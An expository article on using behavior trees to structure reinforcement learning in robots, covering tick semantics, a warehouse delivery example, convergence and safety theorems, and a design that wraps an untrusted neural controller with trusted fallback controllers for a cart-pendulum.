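# Behavior trees as task specifications for reinforcement learning

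## How a behavior tree runs and where learning enters it

A behavior tree controls how a robot or computer-game character switches between tasks. Its leaves are small programs, such as "drive to the shelf" or "is the gripper holding anything?", and its branches hold the rules for which leaf runs at a given moment. The system rechecks these rules from the top many times a second, so a robot can interrupt its current task as soon as something more urgent comes up.

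For a long time engineers wrote all the leaves by hand. Some now train part of the tree with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called the reward. The two methods seem to fit together well, because a tree holds what engineers already know about the order of the work, and learning can supply controllers that are hard to write. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, but they also warn that a controller that learns without regard to the rest of the tree can undo what another controller has just achieved.

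### From game characters to robots

Behavior trees come from the computer games of the 2000s. Who was first is unclear, since game programmers traded ideas in blog posts and conference talks, but *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) singles out the work of Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern and that of Damian Isla. Isla (2005), in *GDC 2005 Proceeding*, described the characters of the shooter Halo 2, whose tree held about 50 behaviors. Its most common branching rule was a prioritized list, from which the game ran the first applicable behavior. A behavior higher on the list could interrupt it later. Isla had also considered giving each behavior a numerical score for relevance and running the one with the highest score, but he judged it almost impossible to tune twenty such numbers into a definite order of priorities.

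The usual alternative was the finite state machine, which has a set of states, each with its own controller, and explicit transitions between them. With n actions, there are up to n² transitions to write and maintain. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) compares a transition to the "goto" statement of early programming languages, which jumps to another part of the program. A tree works more like a function call, in which control passes to a subtree and returns with a result. An engineer who removes a state from a state machine has to revise every transition that led to it, but a tree has no such transitions.

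This argument for behavior trees concerns only maintenance. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) ran the same robot skills under a tree and under a state machine. The robot behaved the same way under both, but the tree was easier to maintain as the task grew. They also reported that industry still preferred state machines. By 2026 trees had become more common. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) cites their wide use in Nav2, the navigation software of the robotics platform ROS 2. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) go further in *BehaVerify*, writing that trees have displaced hand-written state machines across robotics, though they build a tool for behavior trees and so are likely to be enthusiastic about them.

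### Ticks, statuses and nodes

Each evaluation begins with a tick, a signal that starts at the root and travels down from parent to child. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns a status of Success, Failure or Running to its parent.

Leaves are either conditions or actions. A condition checks whether a proposition about the world is true and returns Success or Failure, never Running. An action operates the robot and returns Running while it is in progress, Success when it is complete, and Failure if it cannot be completed.

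The control nodes above the leaves pass ticks to their children from left to right. A Sequence is used for steps that depend on one another, so it moves to its next child only when the previous one returns Success. If a child returns Failure or Running, the Sequence stops and returns that status to its parent. It returns Success only when all its children have succeeded. A Fallback, which game programmers call a selector, is used for alternative ways to reach the same goal. It moves to its next child only when the previous one returns Failure, stops at the first child that returns Success or Running, and returns Failure only if all its children fail.

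Behavior trees sometimes include two other control nodes. A Parallel node ticks all its children and succeeds once a set number of them have succeeded. A decorator has a single child and changes the child's status or which ticks reach it, for instance by returning Failure when the child has run for too long.

The Running status makes a tree reactive. Mateas and Stern's early version had only Success and Failure. As Iovino and colleagues explain in their survey, an agent that re-evaluates its tree only when a behavior ends will always finish its current task first, even if a fire alarm goes off. An unfinished action can instead return Running, and the next tick can still go to a different branch.

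The rules also have a compact mathematical form, on which the proofs about behavior trees rest. Kartašev, Salér and Ögren (2021), in *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning*, define a tree Tᵢ as a pair (uᵢ, rᵢ). Both parts are functions of the state x: uᵢ(x) is the command that goes to the robot, and rᵢ(x) is the return status. For T₀ = Sequence(T₁, T₂):

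- if r₁(x) = Success, then u₀(x) = u₂(x) and r₀(x) = r₂(x);
- otherwise, u₀(x) = u₁(x) and r₀(x) = r₁(x).

For a Fallback, Failure replaces Success in the first line. The result is again a pair of the same form, so a subtree of any size can replace a single leaf. The whole tree is therefore one function from states to commands.

The definition makes two simplifying assumptions. First, the status depends only on the present state, so the tree keeps no record of what it has already done. Designers who want a record can use nodes with memory, which skip a child that has succeeded before but no longer recheck it. Second, a tick takes no time. Serbinowska and colleagues explicitly assume in their verification tool that nodes return instantly and that the environment changes only between ticks. An action that needs a while to compute can return Running in the meantime, but a condition cannot, which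 is awkward if the condition is a large neural network.

### A robot in a warehouse

Rietz and colleagues tested their method on a simulated warehouse robot with wheels, an arm and a suction cup. It has to collect an item and deliver it to a goal while a much larger forklift drives about on the same floor. Slightly simplified, the tree looks like this:

```
Sequence
├─ Safe from forklift?
└─ Fallback
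   ├─ Item placed?
   ├─ Sequence: Have item?, At goal?, Place
   ├─ Sequence: Have item?, Move to goal
   ├─ Sequence: Near item?, Grasp
   └─ Move to item
```

The Fallback lists the steps in reverse order. The robot is meant to move to the item, grasp it, move to the goal, and place it, so placing the item comes first on the list. The robot does the most advanced step whose conditions hold.

Suppose the item and the forklift are both some distance away. The root Sequence ticks *Safe from forklift*, gets Success, and moves on to the Fallback. *Item placed* returns Failure. The two branches that begin with *Have item* fail at that check, and the next branch fails at *Near item*. The Fallback then ticks *Move to item*, which starts driving and returns Running. The Fallback and the root also return Running, and the tick ends.

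Later, the robot has the item and is moving to the goal. Safe from forklift still returns Success and Item placed still returns Failure. In the next branch, Have item now succeeds but At goal fails, so Place gets no tick. The branch below it requires only Have item, so Move to goal runs.

Then the item slips from the suction cup and lands beside the robot. On the next tick, Have item returns Failure in both branches. Move to goal stops because it no longer receives a tick. This is called preemption. Near item returns Success, so Grasp runs. If the item had rolled away, Near item would also have failed, and the tick would have ended at Move to item.

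If the forklift comes too close at any point, the condition Safe from forklift returns Failure, the root Sequence stops at this first child, and none of the actions gets a tick. The tree then returns Failure, which triggers an emergency stop. A condition checked before the actions it protects is called a guard.

The robot recovers from a drop because the tree rechecks everything on every tick, even though no part of the tree deals specifically with dropped items. This works equally well if somebody takes the item out of the robot's grip, a case that Colledanchise and Ögren trace with a ball. But the tree also responds the same way if the item fell because Move to goal keeps letting go of it. The robot could then pick up and drop the same item indefinitely, even though the tree runs correctly on every tick.

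Hand-written trees can get into such loops too. Iovino and colleagues, in comparing behavior trees with state machines, show a tree with two conditions in the wrong order, which makes a robot go back and forth between a cube and the delivery point forever. A designer can find that mistake by reading the tree, but this is not much help when the cause is inside a trained network.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

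At each time step an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. An episode is one run, from a starting state to a terminal state such as "item delivered" or to a time limit. The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

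G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, the discount factor γ is 0.99. A final reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the faster route is better. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

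In the warehouse, the policy observes 37 numbers, including the positions of the arm's joints, the item, the goal and the forklift. It picks one of 6,250 combinations of commands for the wheels, the arm and the suction cup.

The two fields use some words differently. Learning researchers say "agent" where control engineers say "controller", and in work on behavior trees "controller" means the policy in a leaf. The word "action" is more likely to confuse readers. In reinforcement learning it means one command at one time step, but an action node such as Move to goal may run for many ticks and issue a new command at each one.

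### Four places for learning

Learning most obviously enters a behavior tree at an action leaf. *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents* (2015) proposed a "learning action node", for which an expert specifies the states, the possible commands and the reward, and the node learns which command to choose in each state. Rietz and colleagues train three policies for the warehouse, Move, Grasp and Place, and use the same Move policy in two leaves. One leaf takes the robot to the item, and the other takes it to the goal, when it must also keep hold of the item. The reward for Move consists of a bonus for getting closer to the destination and small penalties for wasting time and for hitting walls or shelves. It has no term for the item, and without further constraints the trained policy dropped it.

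Leaves can also be trained by imitation instead of reward. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026) had a two-armed robot act out making a smoothie with replica fruit and an unpowered blender. The policies in its action leaves had learned from human demonstrations. For each leaf, the researchers trained two models and kept the one with the higher success rate. The least reliable action node limited the system more than the planner that wrote the tree did. The tree retried a failed action up to three times before calling for staff, but retrying does not make the action itself more reliable.

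Learning can also enter through a condition. The smoothie robot had no sensor to detect whether the strawberry was in the blender, so a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, compared pictures from before and after each action and returned Success or Failure. In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning* (2025), such conditions are written as free text, and the model checks them while the robot works. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025) describes a robot that screws caps onto vials. Separate trained models judge from camera, force and touch data whether a step has succeeded, and the designers set the weight of each model by hand. Unlike a clumsy action, an error in a condition can make the tree choose the wrong action. If Have item wrongly returns Success after a drop, the robot drives to the goal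 with nothing to deliver, and nothing in the tree sends it back.

A third possibility is to learn the choice between branches. A learning node takes the place of a Fallback or a Sequence, treats the children as its available actions, and runs the one with the highest estimated value in the present state. This brings back the scheme that Isla turned down for Halo 2, except that training now does the tuning. How much it puts at risk depends on where the node sits. If it replaced the Fallback in the warehouse tree, the conditions inside the branches would still prevent Move to goal from running with an empty gripper. If it replaced the root Sequence, it could run the Fallback without checking for the forklift at all. (Researchers have also used genetic algorithms to evolve the shape of the entire tree, which leaves even less of the designer's order in place.)

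Finally, the tree can supply the reward. A well-documented action already has a postcondition, the condition it is meant to make true. Kartašev and colleagues reward the policy when the postcondition becomes true and penalize it for breaking conditions that the rest of the tree still needs. The policy then runs inside the same tree, though it does not have to.

### A program to run or a statement of the task

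*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) uses a behavior tree to specify the task and a single neural policy to carry it out. The tree ticks alongside the policy during training, adding a bonus to the reward when a subtask's condition becomes true and subtracting from it when the condition becomes false again. The tree also restricts which actions the policy can choose. In one test environment, a grid of rooms with a locked door, the agent can only turn and walk while it is away from the door it needs, and can only turn and operate the door once it is next to it.

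*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses trees with logical formulas at the leaves to evaluate a recorded run. The nodes have familiar names but slightly different meanings. A run satisfies a temporal Sequence if it can be split in two so that the first part satisfies the first child and the second part satisfies the second. For example, a robot that picks up the item, drops it and arrives at the goal empty-handed satisfies the Sequence "at some point have the item" followed by "at some point be at the goal". The warehouse tree would have sent the robot back as soon as it dropped the item, because a running Sequence checks its earlier children again on every tick. With a temporal tree, a designer who wants the item to arrive has to write that into the formulas.

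The difference matters most for safety. When the tree runs the robot, a failed check for the forklift stops the actions below it. If the tree only scores the robot's behavior, the same failure lowers the policy's reward during training, and whether the robot stops in front of a real forklift depends on what the policy learned from that.

Even when a tree is executed, it is an open question which of its guarantees still hold once part of it is learned. The warehouse tree is meant to provide at least two. The first is that no action gets a tick while Safe from forklift returns Failure. This follows from the definition of a Sequence and holds whatever the action leaves contain, but it covers only the condition's return status, not the forklift itself. The second is that the item will eventually reach the goal. The tree's structure alone doesn't ensure this, because each action must also finish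 its own part in reasonable time and leave the earlier parts intact. An engineer can write Move to goal by hand so that it keeps the suction on, but a learned version will do so only if something in its training or in the surrounding system makes it.

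## What it means for a tree to converge, be safe and be robust

To prove that the warehouse robot will deliver its item, we first have to define what counts as finishing a part of the task and what counts as undoing it. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) does this for behavior trees of any shape. Its definitions use regions of the state space X, the set of all situations that the robot and its surroundings can be in. Each point in X specifies the positions and speeds of the robot, its arm, the item and the forklift.

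### Success, failure and running regions

A tree Tᵢ consists of a controller uᵢ and a return status rᵢ. The status divides X into a success region Sᵢ, a failure region Fᵢ and a running region Rᵢ. The running region of a condition is empty.

While the state x is in the root's running region, the next state is f(x, u₀(x)), where f describes the dynamics, or how the world responds to a command. Once the root returns Success or Failure, the designer decides what happens next. The robot might shut down, or another layer of the tree might take over.

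The regions of a composed tree follow from those of its children. Here ∩ means "and", and ∪ means "or":

| | Sequence(T₁, T₂) | Fallback(T₁, T₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Success region S₀ | S₁ ∩ S₂ | S₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ S₂) |
| Failure region F₀ | F₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ F₂) | F₁ ∩ F₂ |
| Running region R₀ | R₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ R₂) | R₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ R₂) |

A designer can apply these formulas from the leaves upwards. For the warehouse tree, the root's success region is then the set of states in which the robot is safe from the forklift and the item is in place.

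### Convergence, safety and robustness

A tree converges if the state ends up in its success region S. In practice a deadline matters too, and *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) includes one in its definition. A tree is **finite-time successful** if there is a time limit τ and a region of attraction R′ inside its running region such that, from any starting point in R′, the state stays in R′ until it enters S, and does so no later than τ.

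This definition only requires the robot to reach the goal area, so a robot that drives through without stopping has succeeded. Sprague and Ögren (2023), in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, also require the controller to keep the state in a goal region once it gets there. A hand-written controller may come with a proof of this, for instance because the distance to its target shrinks exponentially. A trained policy usually comes with a success rate from test runs, which doesn't prove that the policy meets the definition for every state in R′.

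A tree is **safe** with respect to an obstacle region O and an initialization region I if no run that starts in I enters O. The obstacle region can be any set of states the designer wants to avoid. A safe tree doesn't have to complete its task. For example, a delivery robot that stays parked in a corner no forklift can reach is safe in this sense.

An agent can just as easily converge without being safe. Rietz and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which a point moves across a plane to a goal and should avoid an unsafe region. An agent they trained without a behavior tree learned the shorter path, straight through the unsafe region.

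A larger R′ makes a tree more **robust**. A Grasp action that always lifts the item within ten seconds, provided that the item lies flat and directly in front of the arm, converges but is not robust. A robot that can reach the goal from anywhere in the building, but drives into obstacles on the way, is robust but unsafe. Robustness also determines how well a tree recovers from accidents. Dropping an item, for example, changes the state, and the tree can continue if the new state is still in R′.

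One more definition is for trees that protect other trees. A tree is **safeguarding** with respect to a step length d and regions O and I if it meets these requirements:

- it is safe with respect to O and I;
- it is finite-time successful, with a region of attraction that contains I;
- I surrounds the success region S, so that every reachable state outside S but within distance d of it lies in I.

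(The published formula for the last requirement also takes in S itself. That can't be right, since I lies in the running region and S does not.)

For example, let O be the states in which the robot collides with the forklift, and let S be the states in which the forklift is at least five meters away. With a step length of one meter, I has to include every reachable state in which the forklift is between four and five meters away. The safeguarding tree must get the robot from each of these states back to S in bounded time and without a collision.

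The guard in the warehouse tree is not safeguarding, because *Safe from forklift* is a bare condition with no controller that could move the robot away. When the condition fails, the emergency stop may leave the robot in the forklift's path. To make the guard safeguarding, a designer would have to replace it with a Fallback of *Safe from forklift* and an action such as "move away", and then show that this action works.

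### Two trees in a Sequence

In 2017 Colledanchise and Ögren published two lemmas about T₀ = Sequence(T₁, T₂), which Sprague and Ögren restate in their 2018 paper. The first concerns success. If T₁ and T₂ are both finite-time successful, and

S₁ = R′₂ ∪ S₂,

then T₀ is finite-time successful as well. Its time limit is τ₁ + τ₂, and its region of attraction is R′₁ ∪ R′₂. The composed tree is therefore more robust than T₂ alone, because T₁ can bring the state to where T₂ works.

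The equation has to hold in both directions. T₂ must be able to succeed from every state in S₁, because T₁ might hand over control in any of them. Every state that T₂ passes through must also belong to S₁, because otherwise T₁ stops returning Success and interrupts T₂.

Sprague and Ögren acknowledge that this is sometimes hard to achieve and to verify. They suggest giving T₁ a small success region and a larger one around it. Once T₁ takes control, it runs until the state is inside the small region. T₂ then runs without interruption from T₁ until the state leaves the large region. A thermostat avoids constant switching in the same way. The set R′₂ ∪ S₂ then only has to lie between the two regions, as long as T₂ can't stay forever in the part of the large region from which it has no guarantee of success. This requires some memory, because T₁'s status now depends on which region is in use.

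The lemma on safety requires much less of the second child. If T₁ is safeguarding with step length d, and T₂ never moves the state by d or more in one step, then T₀ is safe with respect to the same O and I. T₂ runs only when the state is in S₁, and its next step is too short to jump over I, so the state either stays in S₁ or lands in I. In I, T₁ takes over and brings the state back without entering O. The argument requires S₁ to be free of unsafe states.

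T₂ can otherwise be anything, even an untrained neural network, which makes the lemma useful for learning. Sprague and Ögren rely on it when they add a network to a hand-written controller for an inverted pendulum. But the lemma guarantees only safety. If T₂ keeps driving the robot toward the obstacle, T₁ will keep bringing it back, and the robot will get nothing done.

A matching result holds for a Fallback, which Sprague and Ögren derive again in 2023. The second child has to succeed in a state from which the first child can work, just as Grasp makes it possible to run Move to goal. The first child must also return Failure in every state from which it can't succeed. An action that keeps returning Running when it can no longer succeed breaks this condition, because the Fallback then never reaches the second child.

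### Which leaf runs where

To analyze a larger tree, one needs to know which leaf is in control in each state. The influence region Iᵢ of a node is the set of states in which a tick can reach it. Ögren and Sprague define it recursively, starting at the root:

- for the root, Iᵢ = X;
- for the leftmost child of a node, Iᵢ is the influence region of its parent;
- for any other child of a Sequence, Iᵢ = I_b ∩ S_b, where b is the sibling immediately to its left;
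- for any other child of a Fallback, Iᵢ = I_b ∩ F_b.

The operating region of node i, Ωᵢ = Iᵢ ∩ Rᵢ, is the set of states in which the node gets a tick and returns Running. Its controller runs the robot in these states.

For simplicity, we assume that each of the four actions in the warehouse tree returns Running whenever it gets a tick. The large Fallback gets a tick only when *Safe from forklift* succeeds. Its branch containing the Place action gets a tick only if *Item placed* fails, and Place itself gets one only if *Have item* and *At goal* then succeed. So Place runs when the robot is safe, the item is not yet in place, and the robot is holding it at the goal.

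*Move to goal* is in the next branch, which gets a tick only if the branch with *Place* fails. That rules out states where the robot is holding the item at the goal. *Have item* must also succeed, so *Move to goal* gets a tick only when the robot is holding the item somewhere else.

The same steps give the regions for Grasp and Move to item. Together, the four operating regions and the root's success and failure regions cover X without overlapping.

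Changing node i can change the tree's commands only inside its influence region Iᵢ. An engineer can therefore retrain Grasp without changing what the robot does in any state where it is already holding the item. The new Grasp may still make some of those states more common, for example by picking the item up with a weaker grip.

### The convergence theorem

Now number the operating regions in the intended order of progress, from Move to item (1) to Place (4). The convergence set Cᵢ contains region i, all later regions, and overall success:

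Cᵢ = Ωᵢ ∪ Ωᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Ω_J ∪ S₀,

where J is the number of regions. Rietz and colleagues list these sets for the warehouse. Substituting the operating regions shows what each action has to preserve:

| i | Leaf | Where it runs (safe, item not placed, and …) | What it must preserve (safe, and …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move to item | not holding the item, not near it | nothing else |
| 2 | Grasp | not holding the item, near it | near the item, holding it, or item placed |
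| 3 | Move to goal | holding the item, not at the goal | holding the item, or item placed |
| 4 | Place | holding the item, at the goal | holding the item at the goal, or item placed |

The sets are nested, so the requirements become stricter as the task advances. Grasp must not knock the item out of reach, and Place must not release it too early. Two leaves share the Move policy, which must meet stricter requirements in row 3 than in row 1.

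The theorem of Ögren and Sprague has two main premises. The first is that controller i never takes the state out of Cᵢ while it runs. The second is that whenever the state is in Ωᵢ, it leaves Ωᵢ within a fixed number of steps, h. If both hold for every i, then the tree succeeds within J × h steps from any state in C₁.

To prove this, suppose the state is in Ωᵢ. It must leave within h steps, but it can't leave Cᵢ, so it must enter either a region with a higher number or S₀. The number can only rise and there are only J regions, so the tree must succeed after visiting at most J regions for at most h steps each. The state may also skip regions, for example if somebody puts the item into the robot's gripper.

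If no action in the warehouse took more than 500 steps, a delivery would take at most 2,000. Rietz and colleagues' best robot averaged about 1,006 steps, but an average doesn't establish the limit the theorem requires, which must hold in every case.

Ögren and Sprague state the first premise more strictly than their proof needs. They require controller i to keep the state in Cᵢ from any starting point in Cᵢ, including states where the tree would already have switched to another controller. The proof only uses what controller i does inside Ωᵢ, so a learned action needs to behave well only where the tree runs it.

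Designers can also treat a whole subtree as one region, as long as the chosen regions cover the state space without overlapping. They can analyze a subtree on its own too, using an external constraint to represent what the rest of the tree requires. For the large Fallback in the warehouse, that constraint would be safety from the forklift.

A tree can run forever even if each of its actions finishes promptly. Kartašev and colleagues describe a game character that is chasing a cow for food, with a fire between them. Chase cow takes no account of fire and leads the character toward it. The tree then switches to Escape fire, which moves the character away, and back to Chase cow, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. Neither action runs for long, so the time limit holds. The other premise fails because Chase cow keeps taking the state back to an earlier region. In Kartašev and colleagues' terms,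 Chase cow violates an active constraint condition, which is a condition besides the action's own preconditions that must stay true for the action to keep running.

Sometimes an action even has to preserve a failure. In a larger example, Ögren and Sprague describe a robot that asks another agent to place an object if it can't do so itself. While the robot waits for help, its own attempt has to keep counting as failed. Otherwise the tree goes back to the first option, the robot fails and asks for help again, and the tree may never get past this point.

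When engineers know the dynamics, they can enforce the first premise directly. They choose a control barrier function, which is positive inside the set to be preserved, and allow only commands that keep its value from falling too fast near the boundary. If two such sets conflict, for instance because the charger is outside the safe area, Ögren and Sprague drop the lower-priority one. The robot then stays safe, but it may never charge, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

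### Trees that go in circles

Some useful robots break the rule that progress only goes one way. Sprague and Ögren give the example of a robot surveying a path too long for a single battery charge. Its tree sends it home to charge when the battery falls below 20%, then back to the path. The robot repeatedly goes through the same operating regions even though it is working correctly.

Their theorem from 2023 allows for this. They assume that each action has a domain of attraction, a set of states that the action does not leave and from which it reaches its goal in bounded time. They split each operating region into the states outside this domain, the states inside it but short of the goal, and the goal itself. These pieces become the nodes of a graph, whose arrows show where the state could go next. A piece outside the domain has arrows to every neighboring piece, since nothing is known about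 what the action does there.

The next step is to merge all pieces that the state can reach from one another. In the survey example, Go home, Charge, Go to path and Follow path become a single node. The merged graph has no cycles, so the earlier argument still applies. If the state leaves each node other than the final goals within time T, it reaches a goal within T times the number of non-goal nodes. The older theorem and the 2017 results are special cases of this result.

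This is a real generalization, but it depends mostly on the premise that the state leaves a merged node in time T. The survey robot satisfies this premise because its path is finite and close enough to the charger, and because it completes a little more of the survey on each trip. These facts come from outside the tree. The character between the cow and the fire would produce the same kind of merged node, and only an analysis of the actions can show that the robot's cycle ends and the character's doesn't.

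A learned action may have an empty domain of attraction, which the theorem explicitly allows. If it does, the graph has arrows from the action's region to all neighboring regions. If the other actions lead back to that region, a large part of the tree may merge into one node. Assuming that the state leaves this node in time is then nearly the same as assuming that the tree succeeds. One way to justify the assumption is to put a time limit on the learned action.

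### Testing the premises

All of these results assume that the tree switches between controllers according to the true state. In practice, it switches according to sensor readings, and a wrong reading makes it run the controller for the wrong operating region. This happens, for example, if *Have item* still succeeds after the robot drops the item. The theorem can be made to hold by including the sensor reading in the state, but it then shows only that the robot will eventually register the item as placed, even if it isn't. The state also has to include everything else that affects what happens next, such as how much of a path the robot has surveyed.

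The designer also has to know which states each action succeeds from. Suppose *At goal* becomes true a meter away from the goal, but the arm reaches only 60 centimeters. Place then runs but can't finish, and the time limit no longer holds even though every condition works as written. An engineer could work out from the geometry where a hand-written arm controller succeeds, but the boundary of a trained controller's region of attraction is usually unknown. Tests can find states on either side of that boundary without showing exactly where it is.

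The bound on step length is easier to guarantee, because motors have a top speed whatever a network outputs. But the bound depends on how often the tree ticks. If a robot moves at 1 meter per second and a forklift at 3, the gap between them can shrink by 40 centimeters in a tenth of a second. If a slow network stretches the time between ticks to half a second, the gap can shrink by two meters, and a one-meter safety margin is no longer enough.

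The forklift causes a more basic problem, because it can make *Safe from forklift* fail while the robot stands still. Every convergence set in the warehouse requires this condition to hold, so in some states no controller can satisfy the premise. In 1,000 test episodes with Rietz and colleagues' best method, the robot never violated *Have item*, *Near item* or *At goal*, but it violated *Safe from forklift* in 19.30% of episodes. The training may have caused some of these violations, since the researchers mention that they may have had too little data for their learned constraints. But one would also expect this pattern if the robot controls the first three conditions, while the fourth depends partly on a forklift whose dynamics it doesn't know. Since 93% of the episodes ended in success, at least 12% of all episodes included both a violation and a delivery.

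Ögren and Sprague take a weaker result, which allows occasional setbacks, from earlier work on robot task plans. It assumes that each change of region goes forward with probability at least p. With N regions, N forward moves in a row are always enough, so the tree eventually succeeds with probability 1, and the expected number of changes before success is at most N/pᴺ. For the four regions of the warehouse, this bound is about 6 if p is 0.9, and 64 if p is 0.5.

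The result also covers another agent that moves things around a finite number of times, but it is harder to apply to a forklift that keeps returning to the same aisle. It does not apply to the warehouse tree as it stands, because a failed safety check there makes the whole tree fail instead of leading back to an earlier region. Even if the tree had an action that moved the robot out of the way, the formula would treat every setback as lost time, which is reasonable for a dropped box but not for a collision.

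## Adding an untrusted neural controller without losing the guarantees

Suppose a tree contains a hand-written controller that is slow but always finishes its task, and an engineer has trained a neural network that does the same task faster but might fail. In 2018, Sprague and Ögren asked how a robot could use the network without losing the old controller's guarantees. They also had games in mind, where players can usually tolerate a character that sometimes fails, unless the character must finish its task before the story can continue.

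They keep the old controller, add the network next to it, and give an emergency controller priority over both:

```
Sequence
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ Safety OK?
│  └─ Emergency controller
├─ Fallback
│  ├─ Time OK?
│  └─ Model-based controller
└─ Neural controller
```

Normally both conditions return Success, so the tick reaches the network. If the robot gets too close to a cliff edge, for example, *Safety OK?* returns Failure and the emergency controller moves it away. If the network takes too long, *Time OK?* returns Failure and the model-based controller takes over permanently. Engineers derive a model-based controller from the equations of the system, which makes it possible to prove that it works. The design resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple trusted controller can take over from a complex untrusted one.

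When the model-based controller reaches the goal, it returns Success and the tick moves on to the network. To keep the network from taking control again at this point, Sprague and Ögren require both controllers to have the same success region. The network then returns Success immediately, and so does the whole tree.

### Why the network's quality doesn't matter

Their first theorem has five premises, where T is the time limit and M stands for the model-based controller:

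- The emergency subtree is safeguarding, for a step length that the other two controllers respect.
- The model-based controller is finite-time successful.
- The model-based controller and the network have the same success region, S_M.
- *Time OK?* always returns Failure after time T.
- The emergency subtree returns Success exactly in R′_M ∪ S_M, the states from which the model-based controller succeeds, together with its goal.

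The tree is then both safe and finite-time successful. Safety follows from the lemma on Sequences, which allows everything to the right of the emergency subtree to be arbitrary as long as its steps are short enough. To prove success, consider the tree after time T. The network can't run any more, so the tree behaves like a Sequence of the emergency subtree and the model-based controller. If these need at most τ_S and τ_M, the tree reaches its goal within

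T + τ_S + τ_M.

With a limit of 30 seconds for the network, 20 for the emergency subtree and 60 for the model-based controller, the robot finishes within 110 seconds. Without the network, it finishes within 80 seconds.

This formula doesn't depend on how good the network is, so the theorem holds even for a network that gives random commands or is still learning. It therefore applies to reinforcement learning, although Sprague and Ögren's own example uses a different training method. But the theorem can't show that the network is worth adding. The network lengthens the guaranteed time, and only tests can show whether it shortens the usual time.

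### Two thresholds for the emergency controller

The last premise is the hardest to meet. If the emergency controller has a single threshold and the model-based controller must cross it to reach the goal, the emergency controller pushes the state back every time.

In the second theorem, the emergency controller therefore takes over when the state leaves a large success region, S₁″, and hands back control inside a small one, S₁′. The regions must satisfy

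S₁′ ⊂ R′_M ∪ S_M ⊂ S₁″.

The first inclusion means that the emergency controller always hands over control in a state from which the model-based controller can succeed. The second means that the emergency controller doesn't interrupt the model-based controller on the way.

The difficult case is when the time limit expires while the state is inside the large region but outside R′_M, where nobody has shown that the model-based controller works. Sprague and Ögren also assume that the model-based controller can't keep the state there forever. If the state leaves the large region, the emergency controller brings it to the small one, and from there the model-based controller reaches the goal without interruption. So after the deadline, the emergency controller has to step in at most once more.

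### How the time limit works

A condition in this theory depends only on the present state, so the state has to include a clock. In a revised version from 2022, Sprague and Ögren replace the clock with a running cost J, which increases at the rate

L = α + (1 − α)u²,

where u is the command and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the cost is simply elapsed time, and with α = 0 it measures effort. The network loses control when J reaches a limit J_max. For any α above 0, this happens after at most J_max/α, because the cost rises at a rate of at least α. With α = 0 there is no such bound, since a network that does nothing has no cost and could keep control forever. Sprague and Ögren use α = 1 in their example.

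The clock must also keep running while the emergency controller is in charge. If it restarted each time the network regained control, the network could repeatedly drive toward the cliff and be rescued without ever running out of time. The clock can restart for a new task.

Choosing the limit takes judgment. If it is too short, the slow controller takes over from runs the network was about to finish. If it is too long, the robot wastes more time whenever the network fails.

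A time limit also doesn't undo damage. In the warehouse of Rietz and colleagues, a learned Move policy might crush the item within the limit, and then no trusted controller could deliver it. The theorems exclude this case by requiring the emergency subtree to return the state to where the model-based controller works. To rely on them, a designer therefore has to treat a broken item as an obstacle, just like a collision, and write an emergency controller that prevents the breakage.

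### Swinging up a pendulum

Sprague and Ögren's example is a pole hanging from a cart on a track. The controller can only accelerate the cart, and has to swing the pole up and balance it. Four numbers describe the system: the cart's position y and speed v, and the pole's angle θ from upright and angular speed ω. The acceleration u is the command, and the angle changes according to

θ″ = sin θ − u cos θ.

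The model-based controller comes from earlier work by Srinivasan and colleagues, who proved that it brings the pole upright from any starting state, as long as the track is long enough. The network learned by imitation. Sprague and Ögren calculated optimal swing-ups, which use as little control effort as possible, and trained the network to reproduce the command at each point. The data consisted of 354,918 pairs of states and commands. (Some captions in the earlier version call these trajectories, but the description of the training makes clear that they are single points along trajectories.)

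The network is small, with three hidden layers of 50 nodes. Its last layer can't output more than the maximum acceleration, which helps limit how far it can move the state in one step. In the 2022 version, its mean squared error was 0.0021 on the training data and 0.0023 on data held back for testing. It had learned more than the training examples, but a small average error doesn't rule out a bad command in some unusual state.

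The earlier version compares the controllers over 20 simulations. Impulse is the total acceleration used, regardless of direction:

| What controls the cart | Mean impulse | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based controller alone | 8.402 | 20.161 |
| Complete behavior tree | 4.479 | 14.785 |
| Neural network alone | 3.734 | 10.253 |
| Calculated optimum | 3.696 | 10.249 |

The times are in the scaled units of the equations. For a pole one meter long, one unit is about a third of a second.

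The network alone is almost optimal, and the model-based controller takes about twice as long. The tree keeps 84% of the network's saving in impulse, but only 54% of its saving in time. One likely reason is the extra condition in the pendulum's tree, *Near goal?*. If this lets the model-based controller do the final balancing, it would add time but little impulse.

These figures show only the drawback of the guarantee, because they come from the standard swing-up task, which the network was trained for and does well. Sprague and Ögren illustrate the benefit with separate simulations in which the time limit or the safety condition takes effect, but they don't measure how often the network would fail without this protection.

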